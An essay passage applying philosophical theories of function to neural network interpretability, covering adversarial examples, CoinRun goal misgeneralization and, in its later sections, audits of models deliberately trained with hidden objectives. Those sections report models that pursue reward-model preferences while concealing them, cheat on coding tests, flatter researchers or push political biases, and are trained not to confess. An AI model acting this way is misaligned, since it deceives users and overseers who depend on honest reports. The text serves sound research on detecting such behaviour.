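In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) judges whether an artefact is malfunctioning by its intended function. She defines a malfunction as a failure to perform that function when it is physically possible to do so and a competent operator tries to use the artefact for it in the conditions its designers planned for. By this definition, a car that won't start because it has no petrol isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old or a perpetual motion machine that stops.

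The same reasoning applies to parts of a model. If the citation neuron does not activate when GPT-2 processes a citation, the neuron has malfunctioned only if its function is to detect citations. If "citations" is just a researcher's summary of when the neuron is active, then the summary is wrong.

This also affects whether activations can be said to represent something. Millière and Buckner required that a model be able to misrepresent, and we can't call a representation wrong without a standard of correctness. The functions designers give a model don't provide that standard for a feature nobody designed.

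### Adversarial examples

The gap between the whole and its parts matters in practice for adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to make a network give an answer that looks wrong to people. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) describes a photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. In another case, stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign.

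An altered picture that fools one network often fools others, and they may give it the same wrong label. This counted against researchers' first explanation, that the networks had learned accidental quirks of their training pictures. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the networks were using something more informative. They altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the network's mistaken answer. A slightly altered picture of a dog, for example, might get the label "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs.

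The new network could do this because the alterations contained patterns that also help identify things in ordinary photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such patterns from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. Buckner reports that other research groups, some of them sceptical at first, replicated and largely extended the findings.

If the developers wanted a network to recognise pandas, it failed to do what they intended when it labelled a panda "gibbon". Whether it malfunctioned in Baker's sense depends on the conditions they planned for. They may never have planned for pictures altered pixel by pixel, but anyone who designs a system to read road signs should expect stickers and graffiti. Either way, a system can fail without any of its parts failing, because nobody intended the network to have its pattern detectors and so they had no designer function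 to perform. The detectors may have responded to the altered picture just as they respond to any other.

Cappelen and Dever point out that a wrong answer about a stop sign is a *mis*classification only if the system is a stop-sign detector. It may instead respond to some complicated property of the pixels, which they call S, that happened to coincide with stop signs in the training pictures. A defender of designer functions can reply that the developers' intention sets the standard whatever the system responds to, as it does for a can opener that jams. But that intention is no reason to expect S to keep coinciding with stop signs. Ilyas and colleagues' results provide some reason, because the patterns they studied also helped classify new photographs, though not photographs that somebody had tampered with.

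Buckner thinks that a pattern could be a real feature of the object, random noise, or an artefact in a different sense of the word, meaning something that the method of observation produces. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but it isn't part of the scene. Buckner used to get visual migraines while cycling through a particular German forest, probably because of the flickering sunlight. During his time in Germany, the shimmering patterns he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not a feature of the forest.

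A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds see colours in feathers that look plain to us. What counts as an artefact can also depend on what somebody wants. Lens flare is usually a flaw, but J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of flares into his first *Star Trek* film.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell artefacts from real features. One is to classify the patterns and find out which choices in building a network produce them, as researchers did for the checkerboard patterns that some image generators leave in their pictures. Another is to check whether a pattern also appears with very different methods. Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share whatever produces the artefact, so researchers need some idea of its cause to know what to vary.

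Finally, researchers can intervene on the thing the network makes predictions about. If a network predicts how a protein folds from some pattern in its chain, they can test whether changing that pattern makes the protein fold differently. Interpretability researchers usually change the network's activations instead, which shows whether the network uses the pattern but not whether the pattern affects folding. A network could depend heavily on an artefact, and an experiment on its activations alone would not reveal the problem.

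Developers who discover such a pattern detector may decide to keep it because it makes the network more accurate. From then on it has a designer function, like the flares in Abrams's film. But their decision can't explain how the detector arose, because it was in the network before they knew about it.

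## Functions acquired in training or held in present operation

Nobody intended image networks to have the pattern detectors that adversarial pictures exploit, but training kept them, and they now help the networks classify photographs. Philosophers of biology also study parts that nobody designed, and they have two main theories of function. The selected-effect theory defines a part's function as the past effect for which selection or learning kept it. The causal-role theory defines it as what the part now contributes to something the whole system can do.

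### Effects that explain why a part exists

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect theory in the 1980s. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) illustrates it with the zebra's stripes. Some biologists think stripes spread because they deterred biting flies. If so, deterring flies is their function. Stripes also entertain tourists, but that isn't their function because it isn't why zebras have them.

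An effect of stripes can explain why zebras have them, even though causes come before their effects, because the effect occurred in earlier zebras. Their stripes kept flies away and so helped them leave more striped offspring. The theory also allows for malfunction. A part's function depends on its history, so a broken arm keeps its function even when its present condition leaves it unable to perform that function.

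Millikan and Neander limited functions to things that reproduce or get copied. Garson thinks this restriction is arbitrary, and his main example is the synapse, a connection between neurons. In a normal kitten, most neurons in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. If experimenters cover one eye from birth, most of these neurons come to respond only to the other eye. If they deprive both eyes of sight, the neurons still respond to both. So disuse alone can't explain the lost response to the covered eye, and the active synapses must be displacing the inactive ones. Garson says the surviving synapses have acquired the function of carrying visual information, because carrying it is why they outlasted the others.

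In Garson's generalised theory, a part's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce *or persist* better than others in a population. The reference to a population is meant to exclude cases such as rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness has a function. Garson first excluded such rocks because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's. Critics replied that rocks rolling down a mountain do affect one another's survival when they collide. In a later version of the theory, Garson requires members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using the same resources, as animals do at a water hole. This excludes the rolling rocks, which don't use up anything the others need.

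### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss by adjusting one network's weights step by step, not by selecting among many networks. On Garson's theory, a thing can gain a function without being copied, but only if it has competed successfully against others. He denies, for example, that a synapse gains a new function merely by growing stronger when the neurons it connects are active together, because it hasn't outcompeted anything.

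Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* describes a similar dispute in immunology. In the 1950s, Niels Jerne proposed that the body makes a vast number of different antibodies and then multiplies the ones that happen to fit an invader. Rival theories held that the invader moulds the antibody to its own shape. Gradient descent looks more like moulding, because it calculates a correction from the error instead of trying out alternatives. Garson notes that moulded antibodies could still have derived functions, which come from the process that produced them. But as we saw with neuron 131, derived functions may be too general to distinguish one useful feature from another.

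The case is easier to make for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more probable. Garson accepts trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. The probabilities of the available actions add to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. This competition gives functions to the agent's behaviour, but not necessarily to the features inside its network.

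Parts of a single network can also compete, as a small example shows. Suppose that a network's output for an input of 1 is w1 + 2w2, that the correct output is 1, and that training minimises:

½(1 − w1 − 2w2)² + 0.1(|w1| + |w2|)

The second term is a penalty on large weights. If we hold w2 at 0, w1 settles at 0.9. If we let both weights change, w2 settles at 0.475 and w1 at 0. Each unit of w2 corrects twice as much error as a unit of w1 for the same penalty, and so little error remains that reducing it with w1 would not offset the penalty on w1. w1 goes to 0 only when w2 can also change, just as the kitten's synapses disappear only when competing synapses are active. Both weights draw on the same limited resource, the remaining error, so they arguably meet even Garson's stricter definition of a population.

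The result depends on the penalty. With 0.05(w1² + w2²), which is closer to common practice, both weights stay nonzero, at about 0.20 and 0.39. But real training can also remove parts of a network. Nanda and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights removed the memorising parts of the networks that learned modular addition, once the rotation method had formed.

Whether gradient descent selects depends on whether some parts of the network made others redundant, which researchers would have to find out case by case. Garson offers a theory of biological function and doesn't claim that it covers artefacts.

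Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, avoids the problem by following Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions independent of natural selection. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. If feedback stabilises a feature because it has a certain effect, producing that effect is the feature's function, whether or not the feature had rivals.

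This view needs some limit, because things can persist because of their effects without having functions. Butlin gives the example of a leaking hose whose gas overcomes the people who come to mend it. The leak lasts because of this effect, but poisoning people isn't its function. He treats learning differently because it builds up complex adaptations and lets systems reach outcomes reliably. Learning procedures also have their own functions, which come from natural selection or from designers.

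In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise doubt that training clearly involves the right kind of selection, but think learning may be enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on this kind of function.

Shea's version suits trained networks better than Garson's, because it doesn't make a feature's function depend on whether it competed with another feature. Under both versions, h2, the unit that copies the input but connects to nothing, has no function if it never had a path to the output. It would never have affected the loss, so training can't have kept it because of anything it did.

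### What prediction and feedback training reward

Most language models go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of existing texts. In feedback training, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the model so that this network scores its answers highly.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that pretraining and feedback training can give a model different tasks. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed if its task was to give the likeliest next word, but fail if its task was to name the capital. Pretraining rewards likely words even when they are false, so Williams thinks a model with only pretraining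 has the task of producing probable text. Feedback training can reward an answer *because* it is true, so a model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree about feedback training, but describe the tasks as layers. A model's proximate function is to predict the next word, and it can also have ultimate functions, such as stating facts, which it performs by predicting words. They also think a model can acquire such a function temporarily from its prompt. For example, a prompt might list some colour names with the numbers computers use for them, then give a new name. The model has to produce numbers that correctly represent the new colour.

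The argument from prompts is the weaker of the two. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and in this example the model gets no feedback on its answer, so it is hard to identify a past effect that caused anything in the model to persist. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that learning from a prompt has been shown to work like a form of gradient descent. Even if it does, the prompt's examples set the standard for a correct answer, much as an instruction does, so the function may come more from the person who wrote the prompt than from the model's history.

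Feedback training also selects for truth less than either paper suggests. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that asking raters to reward honesty makes the model's success depend on how the world is. But on a selected-effect theory, the instructions matter only insofar as they affect which answers the raters prefer. Raters who check the facts reward answers for being true, while raters who can't check reward them for looking true. A model's function might therefore be to give the right answer about capital cities but only a convincing one about an obscure point of tax law.

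Butlin makes a different distinction, between kinds of training. He compares AlexNet, an image classifier that learned from labelled pictures, with a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In a game, a move that scores nothing can lead to a position where points are available later, and training credits the earlier move for those points. Butlin says that features of both networks have functions, but that only the game-playing network has a goal and counts as an agent.

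By this test, a pretrained language model isn't an agent. When it writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But during pretraining its outputs never affected its inputs, so it couldn't have learned to choose a word because of what that word would make possible later.

### By-products and evidence from training

To say what a feature is for, researchers have to know which of its effects caused it to be kept in training. This is difficult because effects often occur together. Frogs, for example, snap at small black things that fly past. According to Williams, who takes the example from Shea, the habit persisted because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. But all the food was also small, black and moving. We can decide whether the habit is for catching food or for catching small, black, moving things only by asking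 which property made the difference to the frog's survival.

Language models raise the same problem. Researchers have found that activations for place names in some models are arranged roughly like the places on a map. The models may use this arrangement because it matches the world. Or they may use only patterns in how people write about places, and the arrangement matches the map because those patterns do.

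Williams proposes an experiment to decide between such explanations. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to better match the real relations between countries and capitals, then adjust them to better match the patterns of wording, and see which change helps more. For a model with only pretraining, "helps" has to mean that the model predicts the next word better, even when the most likely word makes the sentence false.

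An existing experiment comes close to this. Chen and colleagues (2023), whose work Williams discusses, moved the activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the right countries. But the models had only been pretrained, and the researchers scored the models' answers against the facts. They also didn't test the rival explanation based on wording.

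Even a perfect experiment on a finished network would show only what the network uses now. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who study a finished model as if it had always had its final form. A feature may be left over from an early stage of training, like a vestigial organ. She therefore argues that claims about why a feature exists need evidence from training, which researchers can get from checkpoints, copies of the network saved along the way. Units in image networks that respond most strongly to one class of picture are a likely example of a leftover feature, since they matter early in training but much less at the end.

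Checkpoints can also mislead researchers who only observe them. Suppose that neuron 131 began to respond to citations just as GPT-2 became better at predicting page numbers. A third change in the network could have caused both. Researchers would have to delete the neuron at several checkpoints and measure the effect on the loss at each. If deleting it raised the loss only at an early checkpoint, that would suggest the neuron had once been useful but no longer was. Garson's version of the theory bases function on fairly recent selection, so the neuron might then have lost its function.

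Training leaves another kind of evidence that biologists would envy. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the total change in a weight w over T steps is exactly the sum of the individual changes:

w(T) − w(0) = −η Σ ∂L(t)/∂w

Here L(t) is the loss on the texts used at step t. Anyone with a full record of training could calculate how much of a neuron's growth came from texts containing citations. But those texts also contain numbers and brackets, and the sum doesn't separate their effects from the effect of the citations. Researchers could do that by retraining the network on altered texts, though this would be extremely expensive for a large model.

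### What a part contributes now

Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, published in 1975, doesn't require any of this history. To say that a part x has the function of doing φ, we first choose a capacity ψ of the whole system that we want to explain. Then x has that function, relative to our explanation of ψ, if two conditions hold:

- x can do φ in the system.
- The explanation correctly accounts for the system's capacity to ψ, partly by citing x's ability to do φ.

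If we want to explain how the body circulates oxygen, the heart's function is to pump blood. In the network where y copies h1, the function of h1 is to pass on the input, and h2 has no function in producing the output. If the output is 1 whenever either unit is 1, each unit has a function, even though deleting one alone changes nothing. Two networks with identical weights have the same causal-role functions, however they came to have those weights.

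Most claims about function in interpretability are easiest to defend as claims about present operation, because researchers can test them on the finished network. One example is the "global workspace" that Gurnee and colleagues discussed in language models in July 2026. The term comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. To call part of a language model a workspace is to claim that it has a similar role. Good evidence for this claim would show that many later components read information from that part, and that changing the information there changes what those components do.

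That evidence would be equally good whether training favoured the workspace because it shared information or the sharing was a by-product. If researchers also claimed that the model had developed a workspace *in order to* share information, they would need evidence from training. And if information failed to reach some component, they couldn't determine from the causal-role theory alone whether the workspace had malfunctioned.

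Garson makes a similar point about the kneecap. In one sense, its function is an activity that its shape permits, extending the knee. A crushed kneecap no longer permits that activity, so in this sense it no longer has the function, and we can't say that it is failing to perform it. A defender of the causal-role theory could compare the damaged part with a typical one, but then the standard comes from what is typical rather than from the part's own causal role.

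The theory also gives researchers a lot of freedom to choose which capacity to analyze. Language models can cite real books and invented ones, and a neuron that helps with both has a function relative to each capacity. Someone studying fabricated references has good reason to describe the neuron's role in producing them, but few people would say the neuron is *there* to fabricate references.

### The CoinRun agent

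In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues describe a case where these theories lead to different answers. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often passed the coin and ran to the end.

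| Account | What running to the end is for | What happens when the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Designer function | Fetching the coin | The agent fails to do what its developers intended |
| Selected-effect function | Fetching the coin, and so earning reward | The behaviour fails to do what training kept it for |
| Causal-role function | Depends on the capacity we want to explain | The behaviour contributes to different results, but nothing fails |

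Training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was at the end of the level, and never just for reaching the end. If the developers had left the coin out, running to the end would have earned nothing, and if they had put it halfway along, the agent could have earned the reward without going further. Training strengthened the habit of running to the end because it led to the coin, much as frogs' snapping persisted because it led to food. On the selected-effect theory, the behaviour therefore has the function the developers wanted, which is to get the coin, and it fails to perform that function when the coin moves.

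We could also say that training favoured reward, since the coin mattered only because touching it produced reward. The training history fits both descriptions as long as coin and reward always go together. If a bug gave the reward for touching an obstacle, the two would no longer go together, and developers who cared about the coin would reject the selected-effect theory's account of what the agent's new habits were for.

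Suppose the agent's network contains a feature that detects the wall at the end of the level and steers the agent towards it. When the coin is elsewhere, this no longer leads the agent to the coin. The feature is still working as it always did, so a researcher who looked for a broken part would not find one.

Butlin thinks an agent's goal also comes from its history, so the CoinRun agent's goal is to obtain reward. It keeps this goal after training ends because its behaviour still results from the right kind of learning. Suppose somebody trains a second network to copy the agent's choices from labelled examples, and it ends up with exactly the same weights. Butlin would say the copy isn't an agent, although it behaves identically in every level.

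This makes Butlin's notion of a goal a poor guide to what a system will do. Someone who knew only that the CoinRun agent's goal was reward would expect it to turn back for the coin. The causal-role description, that the agent uses the wall to decide where to go, correctly predicts that it won't. Butlin could fairly reply that he is explaining what makes an outcome a success or a failure for the agent, and that an agent can fail at its goal. But developers who want to predict how a system will behave in new conditions need the causal-role description, however well they know the training history.

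### Using both senses of function

Garson thinks that biologists need both theories, selected effects to explain why a part is there and causal roles to explain how it works. He rejects the idea that each branch of biology has its own sense of "function". Neuroscientists, for example, mostly study how things work now, but they can also ask why one synapse survived and another didn't. He interprets anyone who uses "function" to explain why a part exists, or to say that it has malfunctioned, as committed to a claim about selection. He interprets other uses as claims about causal roles.

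Interpretability mixes the same questions, and Garson's rule works well there. When a paper calls a direction "the refusal mechanism" because deleting it stops refusals, the deletion is evidence for a causal role. The further claim that training produced the direction to protect users is about history, and the deletion doesn't support it.

A dispute in genetics shows why researchers should say which sense of function they mean before they count functional parts. In 2012, the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, announced that over 80% of the genome was functional, although many biologists believed most of it was junk. Critics accused the project of confusing the two senses. Its scientists later replied that both senses matter in molecular biology. Both do matter, but a stretch of DNA can have a present effect without selection ever having favoured it, so the percentage depends on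 which sense is used. A claim that most features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are functional would be ambiguous in the same way.

Garson allows that evidence about the present can support a claim about the past. Biologists who observe that the eyespots on a butterfly's wings draw attacks away from vital organs may reasonably suspect that selection favoured eyespots for this effect. The same inference is more reliable for a network when its present use closely resembles its training. In CoinRun's original levels, running to the end leads to the coin, so an observer would correctly guess that training favoured this behaviour because it reached the coin. Someone who saw only levels with the coin moved might conclude that training had favoured reaching the wall.

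His two-part division is incomplete for trained networks, because they also have designers. Designer functions and selected effects are both standards of success, and they can conflict. Suppose developers want a chatbot to correct users' mistakes, but raters prefer answers that agree with them. Features that make the chatbot agreeable would then do what feedback training selected them for, but the chatbot would fail to do what its developers wanted.

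Garson accepts that even selected effects can conflict. An antibody might have one function from evolution, attacking invaders, and another from selection during a person's life, attacking healthy tissue. A language model's features could likewise acquire one function in pretraining and a conflicting one in feedback training. Developers would have to say whether they are judging an agreeable answer by their own intentions or by one of these stages of training before calling it a malfunction.

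## Whether a network's internals reveal what it was trained to do

Researchers can rarely check a claim that training produced a feature for some purpose, because nobody knows the right answer. But engineers know what they designed a computer chip to do, and researchers who secretly train a model to misbehave know what they trained it to do. Other researchers can test their methods by studying such a system without relying on the known answer, then comparing their findings with it.

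### A microprocessor with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. The simulation covers all 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. They used the start-up of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviours.

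Electrical engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on a particular circuit, such as one that adds two stored numbers. The circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to a description like this.

| Method | Result | Comparison with the known design |
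|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several groups, including one that controls three registers (small stores for numbers) | The groups are real but don't explain how the chip computes |
| Deleting one transistor at a time | 1,565 deletions had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors followed brightness closely | The five examples shown have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
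| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first claim is true and the second is false |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read–write signal | True, but it reveals little about how the chip processes information |

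The deletions were cleaner than most that neuroscientists can make in a brain, but they could still mislead. A researcher might conclude that a transistor is for Donkey Kong because deleting it stops only that game. The transistor does help start Donkey Kong, so it has a causal-role function relative to that capacity. But its designers gave it a simpler job, such as helping to add numbers, and the result would probably not carry over to other games. Jonas and Kording think that if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, deletions would have been more informative.

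The six overall patterns matched the chip's design more closely, but Jonas and Kording recognised the clock and the read–write signal by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, they would have had no obvious way to tell that the clock, unlike the regional rhythms, matters to the chip's operation.

Jonas and Kording tested what happens when people apply these methods naively, and they warn against generalising from processors to brains. The same caution applies to neural networks because, unlike a trained network, the chip was designed part by part by a small team. But if a method gives misleading results on a system this simple, researchers need some other justification for relying on it in a larger one.

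### Networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers later built neural networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler determines which weights carry out each step, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds them. One group used the compiler to evaluate an automatic method for finding circuits.

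Writing the programs was slow, so *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write many of its 121 programs, each with its compiled network. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones and usually have only one or two attention heads. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trained 85 transformers to follow the compiled circuits. These are more realistic and have up to four heads. Some of the extra heads are outside the circuit, so a method can fail by including them. Another network in the collection follows a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name.

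These collections are good tests of whether a method can recover an algorithm, but weaker tests of whether it can recover an aim, because the builders put the algorithm there deliberately. Ordinary training specifies only what to reward, and a network can learn a different way of earning the reward from the one its developers intended, as the CoinRun agent did.

### A model with a hidden objective

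In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a language model that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during feedback training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

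The model's objective was therefore to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. An auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have found a symptom of this objective without identifying the objective itself.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated a model without knowing its training objective, and three of them discovered it. This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes discover what a model was trained to do. It is weaker evidence that they can read the objective from the model's activations, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at auditing this model depended crucially on access to its training data.

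An experiment with sparse autoencoders suggests why access mattered so much. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents. They had to keep those documents from both the auditor and its tools to find out what the activations alone reveal.

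### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which represents an activation as an English description instead of a sparse autoencoder's list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a few short passages about the activation. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, so it doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first train the verbaliser on Claude-written summaries of text, then penalise it for drifting too far from how it wrote after that stage.

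They trained such a system on general text and gave it to an auditing agent that could also talk to the hidden-objective model. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on equally general text revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

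The natural language autoencoder didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits, though. It also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, because they found the Oxford study almost immediately.

The verbaliser may have succeeded for another reason. It started as a copy of the hidden-objective model, so its weights already held what that model had learned about the Oxford study. It might have recognised only chocolate in the activation and supplied the rest from those weights. An auditor could still use the clue, since the knowledge came from the audited model either way, but the clue wouldn't show what that model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

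The grading also used a narrower criterion than discovering an aim, since an agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models. A model could know this without acting *because* of it. In this case, we know that the knowledge and the habits are connected mainly because Marks and colleagues trained that connection into the model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates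 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur at neighbouring words. They also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that the results can fit several accounts of what the activation represents.

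A verbaliser may also just reconstruct the text the model was reading and comment on that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have the same problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing to what the verbaliser could learn from the original text.

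Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for tasks where the descriptions do add something. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Its activations therefore held information missing from its answers to the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone. Researchers should therefore compare a method with a stronger model reading the same text, as well as with the original model's own answers, before crediting the method with special access to the model's internals.

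In one investigation, a model's activations helped researchers discover an unknown fact about its training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, which they later confirmed by finding some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Training had therefore encouraged a behaviour that the developers never intended.

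### Questioning the model instead

Reading a model's activations is worthwhile only if it adds to what talking to the model reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two approaches on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained some versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

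The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in most of them. It submitted up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This test is lenient, but to the same degree for every tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts for the target. The most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0% by making the target continue plain text outside the chat format, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide in conversation.

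Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On versions trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the text-continuation tool reached 86.6%. On versions with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. One of them, which pushed activations toward honesty, made models confess to faults they didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads.

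A sparse autoencoder helped in one case. Using chat alone, the agent recognised a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Given the autoencoder's features, several of which concerned regulation, it asked about AI policy and recognised the bias in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

In another case, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests. The agent had this relevant clue but asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The success rate therefore measures how well a particular agent used a particular tool, and a low rate doesn't show that the information was absent from the activations.

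Questioning a model works only if the model reveals something in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might report honestly even when the model would lie. They also note that asking a model afterwards whether it knew it was being tested lets it draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time. These are good reasons to develop internal tools, but they don't show that today's tools work better than careful questioning. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

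None of the five internal tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested compared the trained model's activations with the original Llama's. Other researchers have had more success by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself.

### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they calculated the average of:

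δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Here h is the list of middle-layer activations. They then inserted δ into a prompt to see which words it made the model predict, and added δ to the activations while the model was generating text.

One model was trained to prefer cats using only lists of numbers, and the words that came up included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another model, trained on false facts about baking, wrote recipes when asked for a joke.

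The researchers gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It could also send up to five prompts to the two models. For comparison, other agents had no information about activations but could send up to 50 prompts to both models. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Broad aim identified (grade 2 or more) | Much of the detail identified (grade 4 or more) |
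|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of 33 fine-tuned models. Both kinds of agent could compare each model with its earlier version, so the activations must have provided the advantage. But an agent could often earn the lowest passing grade by identifying little more than the topic, such as "baking", without finding out which false facts the model had learned.

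To test whether the models used these traces, Minder and colleagues ran each pair of models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along δ with the original model's. For example, if the original activation is (2, 5), the fine-tuned one is (6, 7), and δ points along the first coordinate, the altered activation is (2, 7).

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the traces did contribute to the fine-tuned behaviour. Two of the models improved on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted. Because every training document was about baking, for example, a model could lower its loss by always predicting baking-related text as slightly more likely, whatever the input.

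The traces mostly disappeared under broader training. Adding even one ordinary web document to the fine-tuning data for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, particularly the small Llama model. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none. More realistic training on a single subject left weaker traces that researchers could still partly detect.

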